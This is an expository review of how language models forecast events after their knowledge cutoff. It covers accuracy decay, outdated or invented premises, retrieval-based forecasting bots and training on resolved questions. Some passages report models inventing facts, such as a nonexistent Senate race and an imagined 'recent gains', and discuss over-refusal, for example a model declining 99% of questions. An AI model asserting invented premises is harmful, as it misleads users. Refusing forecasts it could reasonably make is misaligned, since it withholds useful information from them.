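A model can decline a question that goes beyond its knowledge or answer it anyway. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. After the last drop in each model's score, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%.

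For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions in August 2026, with search and extended reasoning off. A quarter of the questions concerned events after the models' cutoffs. The others covered invented people and things, obscure facts, and documents with the answer removed. Across all the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged 86% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini 28% and GPT-4o mini just under 28%.

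These figures come from an automatic classifier. Two people who labelled a sample of 560 responses found more restraint than the classifier did, by about 14 percentage points on average, and the classifier's error was smaller for Claude models than for the others. The real differences between models are therefore probably smaller, although the four Claude models also had the four highest overall scores under the human labels.

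Across the 14 models, scores on events after a model's cutoff had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on invented people and things. This suggests that models decline questions about later events more because the names and claims are unfamiliar than because they detect that the events came after their training.

A model whose knowledge ends before an event does can reasonably decline to say who won. It should still answer a request for a probability, because it can get one by averaging over the states the event might now be in.

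### How forecasts worsen as training data ages

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how much old information hurts forecasts, using Daily Oracle, a benchmark that adds new questions every day. Software picks six news articles a day, and a language model turns them into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, such as which range the Google Pixel 8a phone's starting price would fall in. Each question resolves on the day its article appeared. Another automatic step removes questions that fail checks, such as whether the answer was available before that day. Questions made this way have flaws that matter for tests on past events.

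The version of the study published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning covers 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Without any news articles, the average accuracy of the eight models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice ones. Those are relative declines of 21.55% and 11.33%. All eight models are now old, so the decline may be different for current models. The next table gives multiple-choice accuracy for four of the eight. Guessing would score 25%.

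| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Sept 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

A question tests forecasting only if it dates from after the model's cutoff. Earlier questions test memory, so part of the decline in scores comes from the model knowing less about the period just before its cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored eight points lower on questions from 2023 than on those from 2021, and both years fall within its stated training period.

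Dai and colleagues report that many models' accuracy declined faster after their cutoffs, most sharply for GPT-4, whose multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.2% per year before the cutoff and 18.5% per year after it. But the pattern is not consistent. GPT-4's accuracy on true-or-false questions declined more slowly after its cutoff. Across both question types and the five models with known cutoffs, the decline was faster after the cutoff in six of ten cases.

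GPT-3.5 shows the effect of ageing alone over the longest period, because three full years of questions fall after its cutoff. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 44.4% to 41.5%, then rose to 43.1%, while its true-or-false accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.1%. One weak model isn't enough to establish that accuracy declines slowly, but a slow decline is plausible because a model can still rely on general patterns, which change slowly, after its information about the world is out of date.

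Refusals also contribute to the average decline because Dai and colleagues counted them as wrong answers. This helped push Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy on true-or-false questions down to 36% in 2024, below the 50% that guessing would give.

Retrieval recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers gave models the five articles that best matched each question's keywords, all published before the question resolved. Mixtral improved as the articles became more recent, and it refused less often. Llama 3 8B improved with articles newer than its training data, but with older ones it sometimes performed worse than with no articles. Even with retrieval, accuracy still declined over the years.

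Accuracy declined for most models even when they received the article that contained the answer, although it then came close to 90%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations of language and the world had gone out of date, and that developers need to keep training models on new text. But the questions may also have become harder. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for models with quite different cutoffs, and in late 2024 the researchers switched to newer models for writing the questions. Training one model further on recent text and giving it the same questions would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers leave that experiment to future work.

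## Outdated and invented premises in forecasts

The forecasts described below rely on a premise about the present that is out of date or was never true, which readers can usually detect only from the model's stated reasons. A forecast can also turn out wrong when the forecaster knew the current state. *The 2026 World Cup is now down to 8 teams* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that ChatGPT switched its pick to France when eight teams were left in the men's football World Cup in July 2026. Spain won, but ChatGPT may have had all its facts right.

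### Forecasting without news

Karkar and Chopra (2026) published some of these reasons in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025, after the models' cutoffs. They dropped questions with little trading and used a language model to remove personal ones and sort the rest into six categories. This left 392 questions, from which they drew 25 per category. They gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each question and its creation date, but no news or search.

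The prompt required the models to rephrase the question, list reasons for "no" and for "yes", weigh them, and state an initial probability. They then had to check that probability for overconfidence and give a final yes-or-no answer with a confidence between 0 and 1.

| Category | Accuracy, range over the four models | Average accuracy | GPT-5's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84–88% | 85% | 0.14 |
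| Technology | 64–72% | 68% | 0.24 |
| Politics | 64–72% | 67% | 0.21 |
| Entertainment | 52–68% | 63% | 0.24 |
| Sports | 48–60% | 52% | 0.28 |
| Finance | 40–56% | 47% | 0.26 |

On sports and finance, the models did about as well as a coin toss, and GPT-5 scored slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. That makes sense for finance because questions often ask whether a price will pass some threshold, and the answer depends mostly on today's price. Geopolitical questions often ask about dramatic changes, so a model can do well by answering "no" most of the time. With only 25 questions per category, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the order of the middle categories means little.

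The table gives Brier scores only for GPT-5 because some of the other models' scores are inconsistent with their accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right, yet its listed Brier score is 0.40. A model that picks the answer it considers more likely scores at most 0.25 on a right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so GPT-4.1's average could not exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The prompt asked for confidence in the answer, while the scoring formula uses the probability of "yes", and confusing the two would explain the discrepancy. GPT-5's scores are consistent with its accuracy, though they came from the same prompt.

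One of the published answers handles missing information well. The question, dated 11 June 2025, was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. The model wrote that it didn't have the index's current level and estimated the chance of "yes" for three possibilities: 10% if the index stood at 5,800, 25–40% if it stood between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50–65% if it had already reached 6,000. Its overall forecast was 34%, and the question resolved "no". The answer doesn't include a probability for each level, but weights of 30%, 40% and 30% would give about the same overall forecast.

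Explanations of football forecasts suggest that models often resort to generalities when they lack current information. Schröder and colleagues told models without search to rely on their "internal football knowledge". The resulting explanations mentioned recent form 68 percentage points less often than those written with search, betting odds 60 points less often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points less often. Clichés and other unsupported claims were 18 points more common, but a human check agreed with the automatic labels for this category little more often than expected by chance.

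Search helped most in the round of 32, where it lowered the Brier score by 0.061, compared with 0.023 over the whole tournament. By then each team had played three matches, and the models without search had no data on them, which may explain the difference. The later rounds have too few matches to confirm it.

### Old facts carried forward

One question in Karkar and Chopra's test, dated 11 April 2025, was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A trade war had already begun, and news articles that the researchers supplied in a second run reported recent increases to as much as 145%. Without news, a model put the chance at 12%, on the grounds that large tariff increases need procedures and consultations and are extremely rare "in peacetime" without a major geopolitical trigger.

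The model described outdated conditions, but its forecast still did well. Tariffs did not pass 150%, so its forecast of 12% scored 0.014 (lower is better), while the published answer, which used news, gave 42% and scored 0.176. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the outdated premise was better.

Clear cases of a model backing a candidate who has withdrawn are harder to find. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). One error was a House candidate in Washington who was not on the ballot. That person may have withdrawn, lost a primary or never run. The chatbots also cited websites, many of them wrong, so the test does not isolate what the models remembered.

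A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good has the same limitation, because its error rate combines outdated facts with other errors and none of the answers it tested was a forecast. In October, 13.9% of the answers that seven chatbots gave about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by NPR. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

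The best evidence that models treat old facts as current comes from the test by van Adrichem and colleagues, in which base models named a real but outdated title-holder for 81% of prompts.

### Invented facts

In the *Washington Post* test, ChatGPT's guide for an address in Missouri included a US Senate race that did not exist in 2026. ChatGPT may have repeated an old race rather than invented one, since Missouri elected senators in 2022 and 2024. A forecast of Senate control based on that guide would count a seat that was not up for election. For an address in Wyoming, Claude listed local politicians as candidates for federal office.

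The S&P 500 answer contains a smaller invention. The model listed "mean reversion after recent gains" among its reasons for "no", meaning that prices often fall back after rising. It had no prices from that spring, so it could not have known whether there had been any gains. The index had in fact just returned to 6,000 for the first time since February. A reader would probably not have noticed the invention, because market analysts often mention "recent gains".

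None of these cases involves a made-up score or opinion poll. Schröder and colleagues recorded which topics the football explanations mentioned, but not whether the statements were true, so it is unclear how often models invent results and base forecasts on them. As the coin-toss series showed, an invented result can worsen a forecast, on average, by as much as the real result would improve it.

### False premises in the question

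Sometimes the user's question contains the error. A user might ask "Can the Brewers recover from 3–1 down?" when the Brewers are ahead, and a model without the score cannot check the premise.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models without search could judge statements about events. The models labelled each statement true, false or "Unknown". The researchers measured the correlation between the labels and the truth, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random ones. On reported events, it was −0.001 for GPT-4o and 0.262 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of seven models. GPT-4o still labelled 68% of these statements true or false.

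These models are old, and the statements date from both before and after their cutoffs. Some newer models also accept false premises. Şenol and colleagues found in August 2026 that they often answered questions about people and things that did not exist. Neither study tested forecasting. A direct test would put a false score in a forecasting question and record whether the model used it.

A model can make its forecast conditional on a premise it hasn't confirmed. "If the Rays lead 3–1, they have an 87.5% chance of winning the series" is correct for equal teams whatever the real score, and the user can see which fact to check. Doubting every premise wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could then reject true reports, as Gemini did when it dismissed some from 2025 and 2026 as fiction.

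### Silence read as evidence

Another question in Karkar and Chopra's set was "Will MATS applications open in March?" A model without news treated MATS as an academic programme that usually opened applications in that month and gave a 58% chance of "yes", the correct answer. One of its reasons was "Absent contrary announcements, organizations tend to keep predictable cycles". The programme's past schedule is good evidence, but the model could not have seen a contrary announcement, so not having seen one isn't evidence.

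The prompt may have encouraged this reasoning. It included a sample answer about a company's leadership to show the correct format, and the sample contained the sentence "The absence of recent news increases confidence". Every model received this sample before every question, so these answers may overstate how often models would treat a lack of news as evidence without such an example.

How much silence is worth depends on whether the forecaster would have heard the news. Let *h* be the chance that a change has happened, and *c* the chance that the forecaster would have heard about it. If the forecaster has heard nothing, the chance of a change is

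*h*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *hc*)

The minister has a 23% chance of having resigned by July. A newspaper reader who would catch 90% of resignations, and has seen no report of this one, can lower that chance to 3%. A model with no information after January could not have seen a report, so *c* is zero and the chance remains 23%.

### Open questions treated as settled

People who build forecasting bots for tournaments have reported that their bots sometimes treat an open question as already resolved and submit a near-certain forecast. If the true chance is 70% and a bot forecasts 99%, its expected Brier score worsens by (0.99 − 0.70)² = 0.084. If the event doesn't happen, the bot scores 0.98, nearly four times the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50%.

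These are builders' recollections, and they don't include the prompt and answer that would show what the bot had misread. The test by Qian and colleagues gives firmer evidence of a related problem, because Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know 22% of facts from after its knowledge cutoff. A model that wrongly claims to know a result may treat the forecasting question as already settled.

Comparing the deadline with today's date catches only some of these errors. A match that kicks off tomorrow can't have a result yet, but a question about whether a minister will resign by December may have resolved in July.

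All five errors are harder to find when a model gives no reasons for its forecast. Karkar and Chopra asked whether the Washington Commanders would beat the Atlanta Falcons in an American football game, and DeepSeek-R1 returned only "yes" and a confidence of 0.7. The answer was correct, but it could have come from good judgement, an old league table or an invented result.

### Guessing or declining

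When a model lacks a fact, it can guess or admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures which it does, using factual questions on subjects such as business, law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Other leading models guessed much more. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

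A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out everything it got right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out the approximate shares:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
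| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model tested, but it also gave more wrong answers than the other two models in the table. Whether that is a fault depends on how much errors matter. Under the net score, a guess raises the score on average if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If only correct answers counted, every guess would be worth making.

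This is only indirect evidence about forecasting, because the test's questions have answers that a model could have learned, while the outcome of an ongoing event does not exist yet. The net score also doesn't penalize a model for declining a factual question, but a forecaster can always give a probability. A model with a 4% hallucination rate might refuse forecasts that it could make well, and one with a 59% rate might still average sensibly over what it doesn't know. The test is more relevant to the premises of a forecast, since a model that guesses a company's founding date may also guess the current score of a match.

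Models seem to be more cautious about events than about general knowledge. In the fact-checking test by Yang and colleagues, they answered "Unknown" for 15–36% of statements about events but only 3–5% of statements about general knowledge. More cautious models were not more accurate, however, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "Unknown" least often on events and was the best at telling true statements from false ones.

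Developers also decide which subjects a model should avoid. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude began answering election questions before the midterms, and that a study found nearly a third of their answers about voting incomplete or outdated. When a user asks about a registration deadline, a refusal with a link to the election office is better than a guess, but a refusal to forecast who will win withholds any useful information the model has.

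Some requests force a model to guess. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) gave ten AI assistants the same tournament data before the World Cup and asked each to name one champion. Four chose Brazil, three France, two Argentina and one Spain. The assistants' average stated confidence in their group-stage predictions ranged from 61% to 73%, but the more confident assistants were no more accurate.

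Schröder and colleagues instead compared forecasts by the same model, and found that the most confident forecasts were more accurate on average than the least confident. The average Brier score, on their scale from 0 to 2, was 0.423 for the most confident group and 0.620 for the least confident. A model's confidence can therefore help distinguish its easier forecasts from its harder ones, but it is a poor way to choose between models.

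### A model answer

For *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?*, Paul (2026) asked four chatbots in mid-June 2026, "Who will win FIFA World Cup 2026? (maximum probability)". All four named Spain, and Microsoft's Copilot gave Spain a 16–17% chance, citing betting markets and prediction models.

Suppose this is the latest information that a model without search has, and on 8 July someone asks, "Will Spain win the World Cup?" The schedule shows that eight teams should remain. The model could answer:

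> I estimate that Spain has about a 16% chance of winning. My latest information is from 15 June, when betting markets gave it roughly the same chance. Twenty-three days have passed and only eight teams should be left, but I don't know whether Spain is one of them. I think there is a 40% chance that Spain is out, a 30% chance that it is still in with a fairly easy route, and a 30% chance that it is still in with a harder route. Its chance of winning would be about 35% with the easier route and about 18% with the harder one. If you know that Spain is still in, my estimate would be 27%.

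The calculation is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.159. The weights are rough judgements, but they can be checked against the old odds. The model has no new information, so its average should stay close to 16%, and a total of 25% would mean that at least one of its estimates was too high. The 27% comes from dividing 0.159 by the 60% chance that Spain is still in.

With these numbers, looking up Spain's situation would improve the expected Brier score by 0.021. The gain is small because Spain would probably not win in any of the three cases.

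Spain did win, so the answer of 16% scores 0.71. A model that assumed Spain was out and answered 0% would have scored 1, and one that assumed Spain was still in and answered 27% would have scored 0.53. The second assumption happened to be true, but a model without the results had at most a 60% chance of being right.

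## Fetching the current state of an event by search

A model with no results since mid-June must consider several possible situations when it forecasts Spain's chances, but one search would show which is real. Developers therefore build *forecasting systems*, which combine a model with software that searches for news, adds it to the prompt and merges several forecasts into one. In forecasting tournaments, people call these systems *bots*.

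*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the design that most current systems follow, though earlier researchers had already supplied models with news articles. One of the paper's test questions was whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost the post of Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by 30 November 2023.

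### From a question to a probability

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing queries | The question and its background | Search queries, plus the question itself |
| Retrieval | The queries and a range of dates | Up to ten articles per query from each of two news services |
| Filtering | The title and first 250 words of each article | Articles with a relevance rating of at least 4 out of 6 |
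| Summary | The remaining articles and the question | Up to 15 summaries of no more than 100 words each |
| Forecasting | The question, its resolution rules, the dates and the summaries | Reasons and a probability |
| Repeated runs | The same information, with varied prompts and models | Six probabilities |
| Combination | The six probabilities | One forecast |

A model writes the search queries using two prompts. The first asks for queries directly, and the second has the model break the question into smaller ones first. For a question about an election, the first prompt produces queries about polls, and the second also produces queries about campaign finances and economic indicators. For a question about McCarthy, one of the smaller questions might be whether he planned to run again.

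Filtering articles by their first 250 words cost about 70% less than reading them whole. Compared with a stronger model's ratings of the full texts, the filter kept 73% of the relevant articles, and about a third of the articles it kept were irrelevant. It could discard an article because the decisive fact came in the tenth paragraph, and the final forecast would not show that anything was missing. The system also listed the summaries by relevance, which gave better forecasts than listing them by date.

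The forecasting prompt has much the same steps as the prompt that Karkar and Chopra later used without news. The system then averages six forecasts, halving the weight of the one furthest from the median. For example, forecasts of 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 60% give 16% instead of the plain average of 20%.

On the last day of the McCarthy question, the search found articles dated 30 November stating that he had made no announcement. The model still gave a 20% chance that he would resign by the deadline, while human forecasters had gone down to 1%. He did not resign by then, so the model's forecast scored 0.04 and the human forecast 0.0001. The model's reasoning included his uncertainty about his future, but not the fact that only hours were left. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge.

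### Metaculus's standard prompt

A later prompt makes the model work out the time left. Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting questions and tournaments, published it in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). Metaculus's own bots generally search for news, run the prompt five times and submit a combined forecast.

The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview. It contains the question, some background, the exact resolution rules and a statement that nothing has yet satisfied them, followed by a news summary from a "research assistant" and today's date. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, the outcome if nothing changed, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

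A model that is given the date does not have to guess it. If the model had just written "less than a day", it might have been less likely to give McCarthy a 20% chance of resigning.

The line about the resolution rules should stop the model from treating an open question as settled. It also gives the model information, like the wording in the earlier example that showed the minister was still in office. The line could become false if the event happened after someone wrote the question, but Metaculus accepts bots' forecasts on each question for only 90 minutes.

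Giving weight to the status quo usually favours "no", the outcome of 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 tournament. But this instruction depends on the search, because a model with only old news will describe an outdated status quo.

### Current systems

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It uses *agentic search*, in which the model reads the results of one search before choosing the next. Ten copies of the model research the question independently, and a supervisor model reads their reasons, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor has high confidence in the correction. The system then recalibrates the result by moving it further from 50%.

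On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasters, a single forecast scored 0.118 on average and the mean of ten scored 0.114 (lower is better). A supervisor's final review improved on that mean only when the supervisor could search for new facts, scoring 0.1125 with search and 0.117 without. The researchers noticed that models reviewing other forecasts tend to overemphasise outliers.

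Averaging repeated runs also reduces the error from invented premises. If *n* runs each invent a state independently, averaging them reduces the expected loss added by the invention from *V* to *V*/*n*. After four games of the coin-toss series, ten such runs would score about 0.260, compared with 0.352 for a single run. More runs would bring the score closer to 0.250 but never below it, because repetition cannot reveal the real state of the series. Averaging doesn't help if every run relies on the same outdated fact.

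The company Cassi stays closer to the 2024 design. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) reports that Cassi's system writes sub-questions and queries, searches the web, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models (o3 and GPT-5 in the version described) then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast again. This review improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that by July Cassi had refined how the system gathers and organises information but kept a similar architecture.

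An entry from xAI tied with Cassi's in January using a much simpler method. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and standard search tools, then averaged eight of its forecasts. A system can evidently do well without Cassi's extra steps, though they may still have helped Cassi's entry, since the two entries used different models.

GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, combines research from the news service AskNews, two Perplexity models and GPT-5's web search, according to its maker. The bot also takes screenshots of the web pages that a question names as its resolution source, and a model reads them. These pages often show the latest official figure, so reading them is a direct way to find the current state of an event. Metaculus reports the maker's description but does not credit the win to any part of it.

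### How much search improves forecasts

The measured benefit of search has varied widely across tests of similar systems. In the next table, the first three rows are from tests on past questions, and the last is from a test on markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts.

| Test | Brier score without search | Brier score with search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, 914 questions | 0.206 | 0.186 | 10% |
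| Alur and colleagues, 498 ForecastBench questions | 0.123 | 0.114 | 7% |
| Alur and colleagues, the 76 of those from prediction markets | 0.116 | 0.085 | 27% |
| Alur and colleagues, 64 live markets | 0.361 | 0.100 | 72% |

For the live test, Alur and colleagues sampled 250 open markets each night for a week in August 2025 and blocked the system from the main prediction-market sites. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the score without search was 3.6 times the score with it.

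That ratio overstates what search contributed. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the system without search did much worse than a forecaster with no information. The system must have made confident forecasts that were wrong, probably because it relied on outdated premises. Answering 50% would have removed 0.111 of the 0.261 difference, and only the remaining 0.150 required search.

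The choice of markets may also have widened the gap. A market on whether something will happen by a deadline usually closes early only if the event happens, so markets that closed within days may include unusually many surprises, which a model that expects little change would get wrong. For markets that stayed open, the researchers could only compare the forecasts with the market price. The average squared difference fell from 0.091 to 0.052 with search.

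Metaculus found no comparable effect in spring 2026, when it ran eleven bots that used the older model DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups, including no search at all. Metaculus compares bots by *peer score*. On a yes-or-no question, two bots' scores differ by about 100 × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome.

The bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points (95% confidence interval −2.04 to 8.99), and the one with AskNews averaged 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). The AskNews bot did better than eight other set-ups, including the one without research. But only three set-ups had confidence intervals that did not overlap with its own, and all three used search.

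These intervals are too wide to rule out a useful benefit, such as raising the probability of the true outcome from 60% to 63%, which would add only 5 points. But an effect as large as the one in the live-market test would have been easy to see. If every forecast missed by the same amount, lowering the Brier score from 0.361 to 0.100 would mean raising the probability of the true outcome from 40% to 68%, which would add about 54 points.

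### Why the results differ

The time until a question resolves probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a model's information is a year old, and someone asks whether a share index will be above the last level in its data. If rises and falls are equally likely, the model should answer 50%, which gives an expected score of 0.25. A forecaster who looks up today's level can expect a score of 0.031 if the question resolves in a week, but 0.134 if it resolves in six months, because more can change in that time. The 64 live markets all closed within eleven days, while some of Metaculus's questions ran for much longer. When the company FutureSearch looks for trades, it leaves out markets that resolve within ten days, partly because these markets tend to be more "information-sensitive".

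The question can also supply much of what a search would find. Even the Metaculus bot that did no research received background, the current date and a statement that the event had not yet happened. The World Cup prompts that Schröder and colleagues used also included this information, and search helped little there too.

The benefit of search also depends on the model. An older model has missed more news, so it has more to gain from search, but it may also be worse at using what it finds. Metaculus's test included only DeepSeek-R1, so it cannot separate these two effects.

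A fourth possible explanation is that earlier tests often gave models the market price, which already reflects much of the news. Alur and colleagues argue that this hides the benefit of search. On the 76 market questions, adding the price improved the score without search from 0.116 to 0.103. But search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so in this small sample the price reduced the benefit of search very little.

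### Repeated searches and more sources

Alur and colleagues tested two search services, which they call A and B. In the one-shot version, the model wrote three queries in advance and received the results together. In the agentic version, it could send follow-up queries.

| Search service | One-shot | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |
| B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |

Agentic search improved the score by about 0.003 with either service, slightly less than the 0.004 gained by switching from B to A. One-shot search with B was barely better than no search, which scored 0.1230. This may help explain the weak results for search on Metaculus, whose standard bots also receive their research before they start forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, also concludes that repeated search beats one-shot retrieval. But the differences are small, and Xu and colleagues caution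 against assuming that a model forecasts more accurately just because it has more freedom to act.

Adding more articles does not always improve forecasts. Halawi and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 summaries per question and got the best scores with 15, though 20 did about as well. Their system scored 0.175 on questions where it found at least five relevant articles, compared with 0.179 overall (lower is better). Human forecasters improved even more on the same questions, from 0.149 to 0.142, so the system's gain may reflect that widely reported events are easier to forecast, rather than a benefit from having more information.

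Metaculus also surveyed bot makers after the spring tournament and compared their answers with the scores of 42 bots. Performance had a correlation of only 0.19 with the number of research sources, 0.24 with researching sub-questions, 0.33 with reading web pages directly, and 0.34 with checking similar questions or markets. None of these was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features. Makers who spent more hours on their bots also tended to do better (0.32), so the correlations with research features may partly reflect more careful work.

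### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model on resolved questions so that it uses the information it receives better. Halawi and colleagues had models write 73,632 forecasts with reasons and kept 13,253 that beat the human crowd, excluding those too far from the crowd's forecast. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. Adding this model to the system improved its score from 0.186 to 0.179, a gain about a third as large as the one from retrieval.

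Newer projects use reinforcement learning based on real outcomes, which needs no example reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles published up to April 2025. Most of the questions asked for a name or a place. The model received only news published at least a month before each question resolved, so it had to forecast from incomplete information.

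OpenForecaster gives an answer and a probability *q* that it is right. One part of its reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability *p*, and reports *p*, receives an average reward of *p*² from this part. On a hard question where its best guess has a 5% chance, the average is only 0.0025, so the model has little incentive to look for a better guess. Chandak and colleagues found that this reward alone discouraged exploration, while rewarding only correct answers made the probabilities less reliable, so they combined the two. The trained model became competitive with much larger ones in both accuracy and calibration. According to the abstract of an earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, it is on par with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size.

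Lightning Rod, the company behind Foresight-32B, uses a similar method. Its *Forecasting geopolitical risk with Foresight Learning* describes software that goes through old news week by week, writes questions about what will happen next and finds the answers in later reports. The company's *Foresight V4* reports that a later model is more accurate than any other model the company has tested. Every model in that test received the same information, so the result concerns forecasting rather than search. A comparison with other companies' models does not show how much the training added.

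In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Research agents first collect information about the event. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might next happen, and software calculates the probability that it happens before the deadline, so the forecast depends directly on the time left.

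On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. Always answering 50% scores 0 on this scale, and perfect forecasts score 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 65% to 69%. The trained model was also useful in combination with others because its predictions differed from theirs, and it supplied two of the five forecasts in the best mixture.

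Some of that gain may come from hindsight. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so some dated from after the test questions had resolved. Mantic tested the model on questions that were not in its training set, but training on later events could still have taught it something about their outcomes.

Mantic also trained a version of the model without the research or the tool for describing scenarios. It gained only 3 points and never reached the score that the untrained model achieved with both.

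## How retrieved news can make a forecast worse

News articles made forecasts worse in some tests, though Mantic's model forecast better with research than without it. Even a true report about the current state of an event can make a forecast worse if the model draws too strong a conclusion from it or applies it to the wrong event.

### Accuracy with and without news

In the second run of their test, Karkar and Chopra used the search service Exa to find news on each question and added up to ten excerpts to the prompt. They asked for articles from before the question's date and deleted later ones that got through.

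| Category | Average accuracy without news | Average accuracy with news | GPT-5's Brier score without news | GPT-5's Brier score with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.23 |

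News helped in finance and sports, where forecasts depend on recent prices and results, and hurt in entertainment and technology. Accuracy across all six categories fell only from 64% to 62%. The largest average change was only three or four of the 25 questions in a category, so some of these differences may be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 had the biggest single drop, from 68% to 40% on entertainment.

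Accuracy measures only whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50%. By Brier score, news improved GPT-5's forecasts in five of the six categories, so the harm depends on the model as well as the subject. Karkar and Chopra attribute the losses to three kinds of error and illustrate each with one question.

### Too much weight on the latest news

One question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model gave this a 34% chance. With news excerpts describing an index near 6,000 and "record highs", it gave 54%. The answer turned out to be no, so the news worsened the model's score from 0.116 to 0.292.

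A rough calculation can show that 54% was too high, though one outcome can't. From 6,000, the index had to rise by about 0.8% in two trading days. If its daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, the chance of that is about 28%. The model's answer described such a rise as "common" and gave it a 45–55% chance. It also mentioned that strategists had raised their targets to 6,050, but those were for the end of the year. Although the news had supplied the missing fact, the model's forecast was further from 28% than its forecast without the news.

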